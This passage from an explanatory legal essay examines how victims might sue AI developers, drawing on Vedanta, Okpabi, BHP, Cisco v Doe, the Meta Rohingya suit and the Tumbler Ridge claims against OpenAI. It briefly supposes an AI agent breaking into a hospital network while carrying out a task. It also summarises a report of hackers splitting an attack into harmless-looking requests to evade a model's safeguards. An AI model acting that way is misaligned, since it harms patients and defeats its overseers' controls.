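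The Council of Europe, which includes the Strasbourg court, opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that day, but China did not. A state must ratify the convention as well as sign it to be bound by its rules, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council.

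Even full ratification would do little for the hospital family. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must address the risks but can either apply the convention's rules or take other measures. The Working Group regards this discretion as a gap in protection. The convention also does not create a body to hear complaints from individuals.

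### Where an individual can complain

The family could rely on these duties only if A has accepted a complaint procedure that covers them. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the four states below.

| Home state | Civil and political covenant | Complaints to the Human Rights Committee | Regional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified in 1992 | No | Inter-American Commission, under a 1948 declaration |
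| China | Signed in 1998, never ratified | No | None |
| United Kingdom | Ratified in 1976 | No | European Court of Human Rights |
| France | Joined in 1980 | Yes, since 1984 | European Court of Human Rights |

France also accepts complaints under the economic and social covenant, so if A were France the family could choose between two committees that recognise duties over companies abroad. They would have to try the French courts first. Going to Strasbourg first as well would be risky, because they would probably lose there under *Duarte Agostinho*, and France accepted the Human Rights Committee's procedure on condition that the Committee would not consider a matter that another international body had already examined. If the family won before the Committee, they would receive its "views", not an enforceable judgment. The Department of Justice Canada's *International Human Rights Complaints*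 explains that Canada considers adverse views carefully and in good faith, but that international law does not oblige it to follow them.

The United Kingdom allows complaints under the UN treaties on women's rights and disability rights, which might help if the patient was disabled or the harm involved sex discrimination. Otherwise the family could complain only to the Strasbourg court. China has ratified the economic and social covenant, so it is bound by the obligations that General Comment 24 interprets, but it doesn't accept individual complaints under any UN human rights treaty.

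Besides petitioning the Inter-American Commission against the United States, the family could send information to the Human Rights Committee for its next periodic review of the country. The Human Rights Council also reviews every UN member, but Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) reports that on 10 November the United States failed to take part for the second time.

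Anyone can complain about any of the four states to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which can send the allegation to the government and the company and later publish it with any reply. The Working Group cannot award compensation or make anyone answer.

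## Vedanta and Okpabi: suing a parent company in its home courts

A national court can make the AI company pay the patient's family, which none of the complaint procedures open to them can do. The obvious court to try is in A, where the company has its staff, money and records. The family would make no claim against A, which would only provide the court. The villagers of Bil'in tried this in Quebec and failed because the judge thought the case belonged elsewhere. Communities in Zambia, Nigeria and Brazil have done better in Europe, in claims against mining and oil groups whose local companies allegedly did the damage.

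### The copper mine in Zambia

Lord Briggs (2019) gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others*, a case about the Nchanga copper mine in Zambia. Some 1,826 villagers alleged that, since 2005, the mine had been discharging toxic waste into streams they used for drinking and for watering crops. The mine's owner was Konkola Copper Mines (KCM), a Zambian company with about 16,000 employees. Its ultimate parent was Vedanta, a London-listed group that claimed to have only 19 employees of its own, eight of them directors.

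The villagers sued both companies in England in July 2015. They wanted a judgment against Vedanta because some evidence suggested that KCM might not be able to pay. Suing Vedanta also helped them reach KCM, since an English court can hear a claim against a foreign company that is a "necessary or proper party" to a claim against an English one. Vedanta replied that it was merely an owner and that the case belonged in Zambia. The parties spent almost four years disputing whether an English court could hear the case. The Supreme Court settled that question in April 2019 but did not decide whether the villagers' allegations were true.

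### How a parent company comes to owe a duty of care

A company's owners are not normally liable for its debts or wrongs, even when the owner is another company. Lawyers call this protection the corporate veil. The villagers argued that Vedanta had itself been careless towards them, rather than trying to remove the veil.

The Supreme Court held that English negligence law has no special test for parent companies. Owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to run the subsidiary's business but does not oblige it to do so. The parent's duty of care depends on how far it used that opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the subsidiary's management.

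In *Okpabi*, two years later, the claimants' lawyers sorted the possibilities into four routes. Lord Hamblen (2021), in *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another*, accepted these as convenient headings but warned against treating them as tests:

- The parent takes over the management of the dangerous activity, or shares it with the subsidiary.
- The parent gives the subsidiary bad safety advice, or issues a faulty group-wide policy that the subsidiary follows.
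- The parent issues group-wide policies and takes active steps, such as training and enforcement, to make the subsidiary apply them.
- The parent tells the public that it supervises its subsidiaries in this way, even if it does not.

The asbestos case *Chandler v Cape* (2012) shows how a bad system can lead to liability. A subsidiary took over its parent's method of making asbestos products in a building with open sides, which let the dust escape. The parent owed a duty to the subsidiary's workers.

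Vedanta's own publications were the strongest evidence against it. It had told the public that its board oversaw all its subsidiaries, and had mentioned problems with discharges at this mine. Lord Briggs thought this material was enough by itself to justify a trial. His reasoning may encourage companies to promise less, although investors and regulators press them to promise more.

### Why the case stayed in England

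The Court could not have sent the claim against Vedanta to Zambia, because *Owusu v Jackson* (2005) still bound British courts in 2019. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state's courts may not use *forum non conveniens* to turn away a claim against a company based in that state, even if the alternative court is outside the EU.

The claim against KCM was different, because the villagers had to show that England was the proper place for it. Lord Briggs thought the proper place was plainly Zambia. The mine, the claimants, most of the witnesses and the regulator were there, Zambian law applied, and Vedanta had offered to accept the Zambian courts' jurisdiction. The lower courts had kept the case in England to avoid two trials that might reach opposite results. The Supreme Court gave this risk less weight, because the villagers would be creating it themselves by choosing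 to sue Vedanta in England. Cambridge University Press' *Vedanta v Lungowe* says claimants can no longer treat the danger of conflicting judgments as decisive.

The villagers won on one remaining point, which was the only reason the claim stayed in England, according to Opinio Juris' *A Non Conveniens Revival* (2019). An English court may keep a case that belongs abroad if there is a real risk that the claimants would not get "substantial justice" there. The villagers were very poor even by Zambian standards. They could not get legal aid for the claim, and Zambia prohibited no-win, no-fee agreements. The trial judge found that the Zambian lawyers who might take the case lacked the staff and experience to run it against a stubborn opponent.

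An earlier claim over a 2006 discharge from the same mine supported the English judge's conclusion. About 2,000 people won at trial, and Zambia's Supreme Court upheld the finding that KCM was liable. But it dismissed all but 12 of the claims because the other claimants had no medical evidence. He accepted evidence that they had been unable to pay for it.

Zambia's Attorney General intervened in support of the companies. Rulings by foreign judges that a country cannot give its own citizens justice invite resentment, and the trial judge admitted that some might accuse him of "colonial condescension". He based his finding on the availability of funding and lawyers, and did not criticise Zambia's judges or procedures. English courts accept a lack of funding as grounds for such a finding only in exceptional cases.

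Britain stopped applying the EU's jurisdiction rules at the end of 2020, so English courts can again decline newer claims against English companies. They can do so if the company shows that another country's courts are clearly more appropriate, unless the claimants show that they would not get justice there. In *Limbu v Dyson* (2024), the Court of Appeal allowed migrant workers to sue Dyson companies in England over alleged forced labour at a supplier's factory in Malaysia. English courts can therefore still hear such claims, but it is harder than before to predict whether they will.

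The *Owusu* rule still applies inside the EU. If the AI company were Mistral, a French court could not refuse the hospital family's claim on the ground that B was a more convenient place to hear it, though it might have to consider pausing the claim if related proceedings were already under way in B. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish companies that serve European users, and an Irish court could not refuse a claim against either company on that ground. The family would still need a reason to hold the Irish company responsible, such as that it provided the criminal's account. American courts keep a broad power to decline cases, and *Cisco v Doe* concerns a further obstacle there.

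### The oil spills in Nigeria

*Okpabi* began in 2015 with two claims over oil spills in the Niger Delta. The leaders of the Ogale community sued on behalf of about 40,000 people, and 2,335 residents of Bille sued on their own behalf. They blamed the Nigerian subsidiary of Shell that operated the pipelines and argued that the parent, then called Royal Dutch Shell, also owed them a duty of care.

Two English courts dismissed the claim against the parent before trial, but the Supreme Court revived it in February 2021. Lord Hamblen held that the lower courts had wrongly weighed disputed evidence before the claimants had seen Shell's documents. One of the most important papers, on how the group controlled its companies, had come from a former employee. It showed that Shell organised its work along business lines that cut across its legally separate companies. On these facts, the claimants had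 an arguable case under the first and third routes.

Lord Hamblen also said that courts should ask how far the parent took part in managing the pipelines, not just whether it controlled the subsidiary, because in a sense every parent does. In *Nicaragua*, the court had similarly rejected potential control over the contras as a basis for state responsibility. The negligence test is much easier to meet, however, because supervision or advice from the parent can be enough, and claimants do not have to prove that it directed the particular spill.

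### What the claimants eventually received

Vedanta and KCM settled in December 2020, more than five years after the claim began. According to Leigh Day's *Vedanta Zambia* (2021), a notice from the villagers' solicitors, the settlement covered more than 2,500 people and the companies admitted no liability. The joint statement did not give the settlement amount, so outsiders cannot tell how well the villagers did.

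The Shell claims have not yet reached a full trial. allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026) reports that the trial should begin in May 2027, more than eleven years after the claims started. The Bille residents now allege that Shell's witnesses misled the courts during the jurisdiction dispute by describing the Nigerian company as wholly autonomous. The High Court will examine this allegation before the main trial because it may affect how far the judge can trust Shell's other witnesses. The court has also allowed residents to argue that Shell is responsible for the pollution without identifying every spill that contributed to it.

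A Dutch claim against Shell produced a judgment sooner, though it still took years. Four Nigerian farmers and Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued in 2008 over leaks near three villages. In 2021, the Hague Court of Appeal held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for two of the spills, according to Rechtspraak's *Shell Nigeria liable for oil spills in Nigeria* (2021). Shell had blamed sabotage, which is a defence under Nigerian law only if the company proves it beyond reasonable doubt. The court found that Shell had not done so for those two leaks.

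According to Milieudefensie's *Nigerian farmers and Friends of the Earth win oil pollution case* (2021), the court found that the parent had a duty to ensure that the subsidiary installed a leak detection system. The court ordered the subsidiary, not the parent, to pay compensation. In December 2022 Shell agreed to pay €15 million to the communities, again without admitting liability.

The largest case concerns the Fundão dam near Mariana in Brazil, which collapsed on 5 November 2015. The dam held waste from an iron ore mine run by Samarco, a joint venture between the Brazilian company Vale and a subsidiary of BHP, the Anglo-Australian mining group. About 40 million cubic metres of waste destroyed a village, killed 19 people and polluted the River Doce all the way to the sea (Taylor, 2025, *High Court rules that BHP is liable for the collapse of the Fundão Dam*).

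Victims sued BHP in England in 2018. A judge threw the case out as unmanageable in 2020, but the Court of Appeal restored it in 2022. The High Court held BHP liable after a trial on 14 November 2025, ten years after the dam collapsed. In a 2026 follow-up judgment, *Município de Mariana v BHP*, Mrs Justice O'Farrell summarised her findings. BHP was strictly liable as a "polluter" under Brazilian environmental law. It was also at fault under Brazil's civil code, because it had allowed the dam to be raised when that was unsafe.

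This is the first of these cases in which an English court has held a parent group liable after a trial, but it doesn't settle what *Vedanta* left open, because the judge applied Brazilian law. That law can make someone only indirectly responsible for a polluting activity pay for the damage. Establishing a duty of care under English law would have required much more proof.

The Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal on 6 May 2026, according to Serle Court's *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation* (2026). The claim is worth up to £36 billion, but the trial to decide compensation has not yet taken place. Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2026) reports more than 600,000 claimants and costs that had passed £300 million by the time of the appeal ruling.

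Few of those claimants could have paid for the litigation, so outside investors funded it in return for a share of the proceeds. *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026) describes two such funders backing rival law firms that want to run the case. In October 2026 an English court blocked a change of lawyers (Caixeta, 2026, *Justiça inglesa mantém escritório em ação bilionária da tragédia de Mariana*). BHP complained that the dispute had disrupted preparations for the compensation trial.

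In October 2024, the mining companies agreed a settlement in Brazil that they valued at 170 billion reais, about $30 billion. It is hard to know how much the English case contributed, but the pressure of the London trial, which opened that month, probably helped.

### Suing the developer of a hosted model

An AI developer usually controls the harmful activity more directly than Vedanta did. It trains the model, runs it on servers it owns or rents, writes the rules for users and decides whose account to close. Even if a local subsidiary signs up the customers in B, the parent is managing the dangerous activity itself, which is the first route in *Okpabi*. The hospital family would therefore spend little time on the corporate veil, and their first real difficulty would be the ordinary law of negligence.

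A's courts are also a more natural place for version one than England was for the Zambian villagers' claim. In *Vedanta*, almost everything that mattered had happened in Zambia. In version one, the hospital and the medical evidence are in B, but the AI company made its monitoring decisions in A, and the records of the criminal's requests are there too. If the company asked an English court to decline the case, the outcome would depend partly on how well B's courts could deal with it. A family in a rich country with good lawyers could not use the argument that kept the villagers' claim in England, which was that they might not get justice in Zambia.

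Access to the company's records is probably the best reason to sue in A. An English judge, unlike the UN Human Rights Committee, can order a company to disclose its internal documents. Lord Briggs thought it "blindingly obvious" that the case against Vedanta would depend on such documents.

A court in A would often apply B's law. The EU's Rome II regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the careless act took place. That law determines whether the company owed a duty and how much it must pay, but the court can take account of the safety rules in force where the company acted.

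An English court held BHP strictly liable under Brazilian law. If B had a statute before the attack that made operators of AI systems strictly liable, a court in A following Rome II should apply that statute too, unless the result was clearly incompatible with A's public policy. B can therefore influence what a foreign developer owes its victims without A's agreement. American states have their own rules on which law applies, so the result is less certain there. The other steps assume that B has no such statute and that its negligence law resembles England's, as the parties in *Okpabi* agreed that Nigeria's did.

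The patient would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, although they had no contract with it and may never have heard of it. English law rarely makes anyone liable for failing to stop another person's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The owners were not liable, as they did not know of earlier attempts to start fires there.

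The main exception applies when the defendant had some responsibility for the wrongdoer or the danger. Lord Briggs traced the law on parent companies back to *Dorset Yacht v Home Office* (1970). Seven boys from a youth detention centre had escaped from an island where officers were supposed to be supervising them, and damaged yachts moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht owners a duty.

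The family would say that the AI company could likewise see what the criminal was doing and could stop it. Their complaint also goes beyond a failure to intervene, because the company's own servers produced the help the criminal used. The company would reply that it has millions of users and no custody of any of them. It could add that in *Dorset Yacht* the boats were close to the island, and one of the judges, Lord Diplock, confined the duty to owners whose property was nearby. A criminal on a computer network can reach a hospital anywhere, so distance doesn't limit who the victims might be.

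AI developers also publish policies saying that they monitor their systems for hacking and ban offenders. The family could rely on the fourth route by comparing these policies with Vedanta's reports, though that route is the least tested of the four and the Court made no ruling on it in *Okpabi*. A judge could reasonably hold that a promise to supervise one mine near known villages is more definite than a general statement about misuse. But if a company's records showed that it had flagged the criminal's account and done nothing, the family would hardly need the published policy.

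To establish breach, the family would have to show that the company fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, which they would try to prove from what other developers do. Anthropic's November 2025 report would help the family, because it describes how the company detected a hacking campaign on its own model and closed the accounts. It would also help the defence, because the hackers had claimed to work for a security firm and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Legitimate security testers make many of the same requests, and a developer that refused all of them would leave hospitals less secure.

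Complying with A's rules would help the company but would not usually be a complete defence. The family would have to show more than that a better filter existed. Their best evidence would be that the company skipped a cheap check or ignored a warning.

The AI company would say that the user who committed the crime caused the death, much as Shell blames thieves for oil spills. Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs* reports Shell's argument that the communities cannot use alleged systemic failings to make it liable for damage caused largely by "endemic oil theft". The communities argue that Shell knew about the thieves and failed to protect its pipelines. In June 2025 the High Court left open the possibility of such liability, but Shell read the ruling as limiting it to exceptional circumstances.

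In English law, a deliberate crime normally breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant had a duty to guard against that very crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked and had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took. The dispute would therefore be mostly about whether the company had a duty to prevent criminals from using its model for hacking. If the family established that duty, the company could not easily escape liability by pointing out that a criminal did the hacking.

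The family must also show that the patient would probably have lived if the company had taken care. The company would argue that a criminal it blocked would have gone to another model, perhaps one with public weights. That is plausible in general, but a court would want evidence about this criminal, such as failed attempts with other tools.

The medical evidence could be just as difficult. In September 2020 ransomware disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city. Prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but could not show that the delay had caused her death. Civil courts require less certainty than criminal ones, but her family would still need doctors to explain what an earlier operation would have achieved.

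Version three involves no criminal, so the company cannot blame an intervening crime. The agent was carrying out the company's service when it broke into the hospital, and since July 2026 developers cannot easily call such behaviour unforeseeable. The family and the company might still dispute whether the user who set the task should share the blame.

Even a strong claim might not be worth bringing. The cases against Vedanta, Shell and BHP attracted lawyers because thousands of people could share the cost of one trial. A family suing over one death could not do this, and B's law would determine the damages, which may be low. English judges can also limit the costs a winner recovers to an amount proportionate to the sum in dispute. A claim would be easier to bring if the attack had closed a hundred hospitals rather than one.

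### The EU's due diligence directive

In 2024 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which would have helped claimants with several of these problems. It required large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their supply chains, and to prevent or end it. The largest companies were to start complying in 2027. The directive also applied to foreign companies that sold enough in the EU, so it would have covered the big American technology groups.

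Its most important provision for victims was Article 29, which would have required a company to compensate the people the rules protected if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end such harm and so caused them damage. Claimants would not have needed to establish a duty of care first. They would have had at least five years to sue, could have let a trade union or campaign group bring the claim for them, and could have relied on the directive even where another country's law governed the case.

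The directive might not have helped the hospital family much, because it dealt mainly with how companies make things. It covered some distribution, but not what customers do with a product, and a developer would have argued that the criminal's attack was a customer's use of the model. The family's best reply would have been that running a hosted model is part of the company's own operations and that the directive's list of protected rights included the right to life, but no court had the chance to rule on either argument.

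The directive was a better fit for people whom AI companies harm while building their models. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, focuses on these earlier stages, including low-paid workers in Kenya who processed violent text for OpenAI. Johnston concludes that some supply-chain laws already apply to AI companies but have serious gaps between them.

The EU then cut the directive back before any company had to comply. The European Commission proposed the changes in February 2025 as part of its "Omnibus" package to reduce the burden on business, and the final version became law in early 2026. It removed the right to compensation under EU-wide rules, the requirement that this right override foreign law, and the provision for unions and campaign groups to sue. National law now decides whether a company is liable, although victims who win must still be able to get full compensation.

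The rules also cover fewer companies now. The 2024 text applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The new thresholds are 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, or €1.5 billion of sales inside the EU for foreign companies. The duties now start in July 2029. Google and Microsoft should be above the threshold, while Mistral is almost certainly too small.

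Supporters of the changes argued that European firms faced heavy costs that their competitors did not, and that a single set of liability rules would have fit poorly with 27 national legal systems. Under the changes, claimants' rights depend on where the company is based. Since 2017, French law has let victims seek compensation when a very large French company's failure to plan for or prevent serious harm injures them. Germany's supply chain law imposes similar duties but provides that breaching them does not by itself give anyone a civil claim.

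## Cisco v Doe: the closing of US federal courts to international law claims

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the hospital patient's family would be more likely to sue in the United States than in England or France. For more than forty years, American federal courts let some foreigners sue for violations of international law, which few other countries allowed. The US Supreme Court ended nearly all of those claims on 23 June 2026 in Cisco v Doe, a case about surveillance technology. Foreigners can still sue American companies under ordinary tort law, but several rules make that difficult when the injury happened abroad.

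### What the plaintiffs said Cisco had done

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports that twelve Chinese nationals and one American accused Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, of helping the Chinese government find and torture the movement's followers.

Justice Sotomayor summarised the plaintiffs' account in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). No court has tested that account, and the judges had to assume it was true at that stage. The plaintiffs allege that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a system, the "Golden Shield", to track Falun Gong online. Chinese engineers could not build it, so the party invited American companies to bid. Cisco's marketing promised to serve the campaign against Falun Gong,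 and Cisco won the contracts. Its engineers, working in the United States, designed a system that recognised followers from their patterns of internet use and shared the results with the party. Officials then threatened some plaintiffs into renouncing their beliefs, using information about their relatives. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise its products for repression.

The plaintiffs sued in 2011 and lost in the trial court in 2014. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived the case in 2023. The US Justice Department then backed Cisco in the Supreme Court.

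### The Alien Tort Statute before 2026

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations" or of a US treaty. It doesn't list the wrongs that a foreigner can sue over. In *Cisco*, the parties disputed whether judges could create new "causes of action", or rights to sue over particular wrongs.

Congress passed the Alien Tort Statute after assaults and insults to foreign diplomats had embarrassed the new country, but lawyers hardly used it for almost two centuries. In *Filartiga v Peña-Irala* (1980), an appeals court in New York let a Paraguayan father sue a Paraguayan police official over his son's death by torture in Paraguay. Other victims of human rights abuses then brought their own suits. In 1991 Congress added the Torture Victim Protection Act, which gives people an express right to sue individuals who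 commit torture or killings with a foreign government's authority.

The Supreme Court first interpreted the 1789 statute in *Sosa v Alvarez-Machain* (2004), which also limits claims against the US government over injuries abroad. The Court rejected a Mexican doctor's claim for arbitrary detention. But it said judges could, with great caution, allow new claims for breaches of rules as definite and widely accepted as those Congress had in mind in 1789, which prohibited piracy, violations of safe conduct and attacks on the rights of ambassadors. Judges also had to consider whether allowing a new claim would be prudent, including its effect on foreign relations.

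Later rulings narrowed the statute's reach. In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell of complicity in abuses by Nigerian forces, and the Court held that the statute does not cover violations that happen outside the United States. In *Jesner* (2018), a case against a Jordanian bank accused of moving money for terrorist groups, the Court held that foreign companies cannot be sued under the statute. In *Nestlé* (2021), Malians said traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The Court held that general corporate activity in the United States, such as decisions at headquarters, was not enough to connect such a claim to the country. After these rulings, the strongest remaining claims were against American companies that had done the harmful work in the United States, which is what the plaintiffs alleged against Cisco.

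### The two holdings

By six votes to three, the Court held that judges may not create new causes of action for violations of international law. Justice Barrett's majority opinion relied mainly on the separation of powers, because the decision to let people sue belongs to Congress. Since *Sosa*, the Court has nearly stopped judges from creating rights to sue in other areas of law, and one sound reason to think that Congress might hesitate is now enough to stop them. Barrett found two such reasons that apply to every claim under the statute. Suits can affect foreign policy, since even a suit against an American company usually requires judges to rule on atrocities by a foreign government, and Congress had already created its own remedy in the torture act.

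Barrett added that the Supreme Court had never approved a new claim, so nobody could have relied on getting one. In *Sosa*, the Court had predicted a narrow class of suitable cases, and the majority concluded that this class is "a null set". The ruling does not affect the three offences of 1789. It also ended the claim that Cisco had aided and abetted the Chinese government, since nobody can be liable for helping with a violation that gives no right to sue.

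The second holding concerned the American plaintiff, who had sued two Cisco executives under the torture act. Under that act, a person who "subjects" someone to torture is liable. The majority read "subjects" to mean causing someone to undergo torture, and reasoned that a person who aids and abets may be one or more steps away from the torturer. Congress had not mentioned aiding and abetting, and the majority thought that settled the question. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result but not that Congress must use particular words, so only Justice Sotomayor dissented on this point. The act would have been little use against an AI company anyway, because the Court decided in 2012 that only human beings can be liable under it.

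### The dissenters' case

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson on the Alien Tort Statute, argued that the plaintiffs should have won under *Sosa*. Cisco had not disputed that torture and the other alleged abuses break universal rules, or that international law also holds responsible those who assist in them. She considered the foreign policy objection weak in this case. Congress and several administrations had publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China was not a party, and it had not asked the court to decline the case, as it had in an earlier American suit against its officials. Judges could still dismiss any particular suit that did endanger foreign relations.

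The dissenters also relied on history. In 1792, Americans abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, and Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, and the Attorney General both wrote that federal courts could hear civil claims over such raids. Those wrongs did not involve piracy, safe conducts or ambassadors. Foreign governments had complained about the raids, so leaving victims without a remedy can damage foreign relations too. In modern times, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea have urged American courts to hear cases under the statute. Judges had also kept claims under control, since a study found that plaintiffs had filed only 300 suits under the statute by 2022 and had succeeded in 52.

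Finally, Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) also concludes that the decision effectively overruled *Sosa*. The dissent seems stronger on the history, because the majority has trouble explaining why judges may hear claims for piracy but not for genocide. The majority answers that judges in 1789 believed they were discovering such claims in existing law, while modern judges know they would be creating them. That is a reason for modern judges to be careful, but it less clearly justifies defeating what Congress expected the statute to do.

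A jury had found the military contractor CACI liable over the torture of detainees in Iraq. In July 2026, soon after *Cisco*, the company asked an appeals court to throw out that judgment because of the ruling (CACI, 2026).

### Who loses a claim

The hospital family loses very little from *Cisco*. A private criminal's attack on one hospital was unlikely to count as a violation of the law of nations the way torture or genocide does, so the family would have had to rely on tort law even under *Sosa*.

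The ruling matters more to people whose own government persecutes them with an American company's AI. A general-purpose model can sort messages, recognise faces and summarise files, so a company could now supply much of what the Golden Shield allegedly did without designing a special system. Suppose a company in A knowingly adapted its model to help B's police find dissidents. B, the affected state, would be the persecutor, and neither its government nor its courts would help the victims. If A were the United States, the victims could no longer bring an international law claim there either.

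They could still sue for negligence, wrongful death or battery under the law of an American state, but they would have less time. Federal judges had generally allowed ten years for claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a period they borrowed from the torture act. California allows two years for most personal injury claims.

### The Rohingya suit and Section 230

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from western Myanmar, where soldiers and civilians attacked them and drove many from their homes. Two refugees sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in California on behalf of others in the same position, claiming at least $150 billion for negligence and product liability. They alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them more, and that the likes and comments these posts received encouraged users to write more.

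The trial judge dismissed the case because it was filed too late. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that the refugees sued about three years after a study Facebook had commissioned found that the company had not done enough to prevent incitement. On 28 April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 instead. Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The judges held that a platform acts as a publisher when it chooses which posts to show people, even if an algorithm makes the choice.

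The refugees tried to avoid Section 230 by calling Facebook a badly designed product. That argument had worked against Snapchat, whose speed filter had allegedly encouraged young people to drive dangerously. In *Jane Doe 1; Jane Doe 2 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), the judges distinguished the two cases because the Snapchat claim did not depend on what any other user had posted, whereas the harm in Myanmar came from the content of other people's posts. They reasoned that Meta had supplied something like blank text boxes and had not treated posts against the Rohingya differently from the rest.

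The result followed from the court's precedents, but none of the three judges was comfortable with them. Two wanted a larger panel to reconsider whether Section 230 should protect recommendations, and the third wrote that the court had turned the section into an all-purpose shield. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman describes the facts as a straightforward case for Section 230.

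An AI developer would find it harder to use this defence, because Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's information, and a model writes its answers itself. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations. A developer could answer that the model only recombines text from its users and its training data. That answer seems weak in version one of the hospital case if the model wrote new code for the attack, and weaker still in version three, because breaking into a network is not publishing. Even a failed defence can delay a trial, although perhaps less than before. MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* reports that the appeals court dismissed the two companies' appeals over rulings on the section, which suggests that a company that loses the argument early will usually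 have to wait until after trial to appeal.

The Rohingya decision also suggests that B could help its victims by passing a statute that makes AI developers liable to them. The refugees had argued that Myanmar's law should apply because it has no equivalent of Section 230. Under California's rules, a judge compares the strength of each place's interest in having its own law applied. The refugees' expert could not find any Myanmar case about a social media company, and the two statutes they cited were about other matters. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people but held that it had not written that interest into its law. If B had a liability statute, the family could show that B had done so. Judge Nelson would not have let even such a statute override Section 230, which is federal law, but it could still replace California's ordinary negligence rules.

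### Tumbler Ridge and the choice of court

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, six people at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but she opened another. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the first account wanted to contact the Canadian authorities (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

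The parents of a wounded girl were the first to sue OpenAI, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March (Fortune, 2026). One victim then dropped a Canadian suit to sue in California (The Star, *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman*, 2026). On 29 April, seven suits were filed in federal court in San Francisco, with claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting and product liability, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026). Students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more on 2 September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Later that month, the government of British Columbia also sued in California, complaining that the company would not hand over the shooter's conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). By November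 there were 41 suits.

OpenAI's first response was *forum non conveniens*. The leading American case is *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), about a small plane that crashed in Scotland and killed six Scottish people. The representative of the passengers' estates sued the American manufacturers in the United States and admitted doing so because American law was more favourable. The Supreme Court let the trial judge send the case to Scotland. It held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's, and that less generous law abroad should not normally count unless the remedy there is so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy at all. Judges also weigh practical matters, such as where the witnesses are, and each place's interest in the dispute.

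The doctrine can remove very large cases from US courts. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, and in 1986 a New York judge sent the claims to India. The company had to accept the Indian courts' authority, and in 1989 it settled for $470 million, which many survivors thought far too little.

OpenAI's argument resembles the one the manufacturers made in *Piper*. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its claim that British Columbia's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there. The shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's argument that a California court cannot compel the Canadian witnesses to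 testify. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California. McIntyre also reports their argument that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. GX94, a Canadian radio station, reports that caps on damages were one reason for suing in California.

Under *Piper*, the low damages will probably carry little weight unless the judge thinks they leave the families with no real remedy. Better arguments are where the decisions were made and the province's own choice of court. OpenAI says that British Columbia's interests require a trial there, yet the province's government chose California. That choice doesn't solve the problem of compelling witnesses, and California courts have not always been welcoming to foreign plaintiffs. In *Fox Factory, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a cyclist from British Columbia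 sued a Californian parts maker over an accident in Canada, and the appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider a refusal to dismiss or pause the case.

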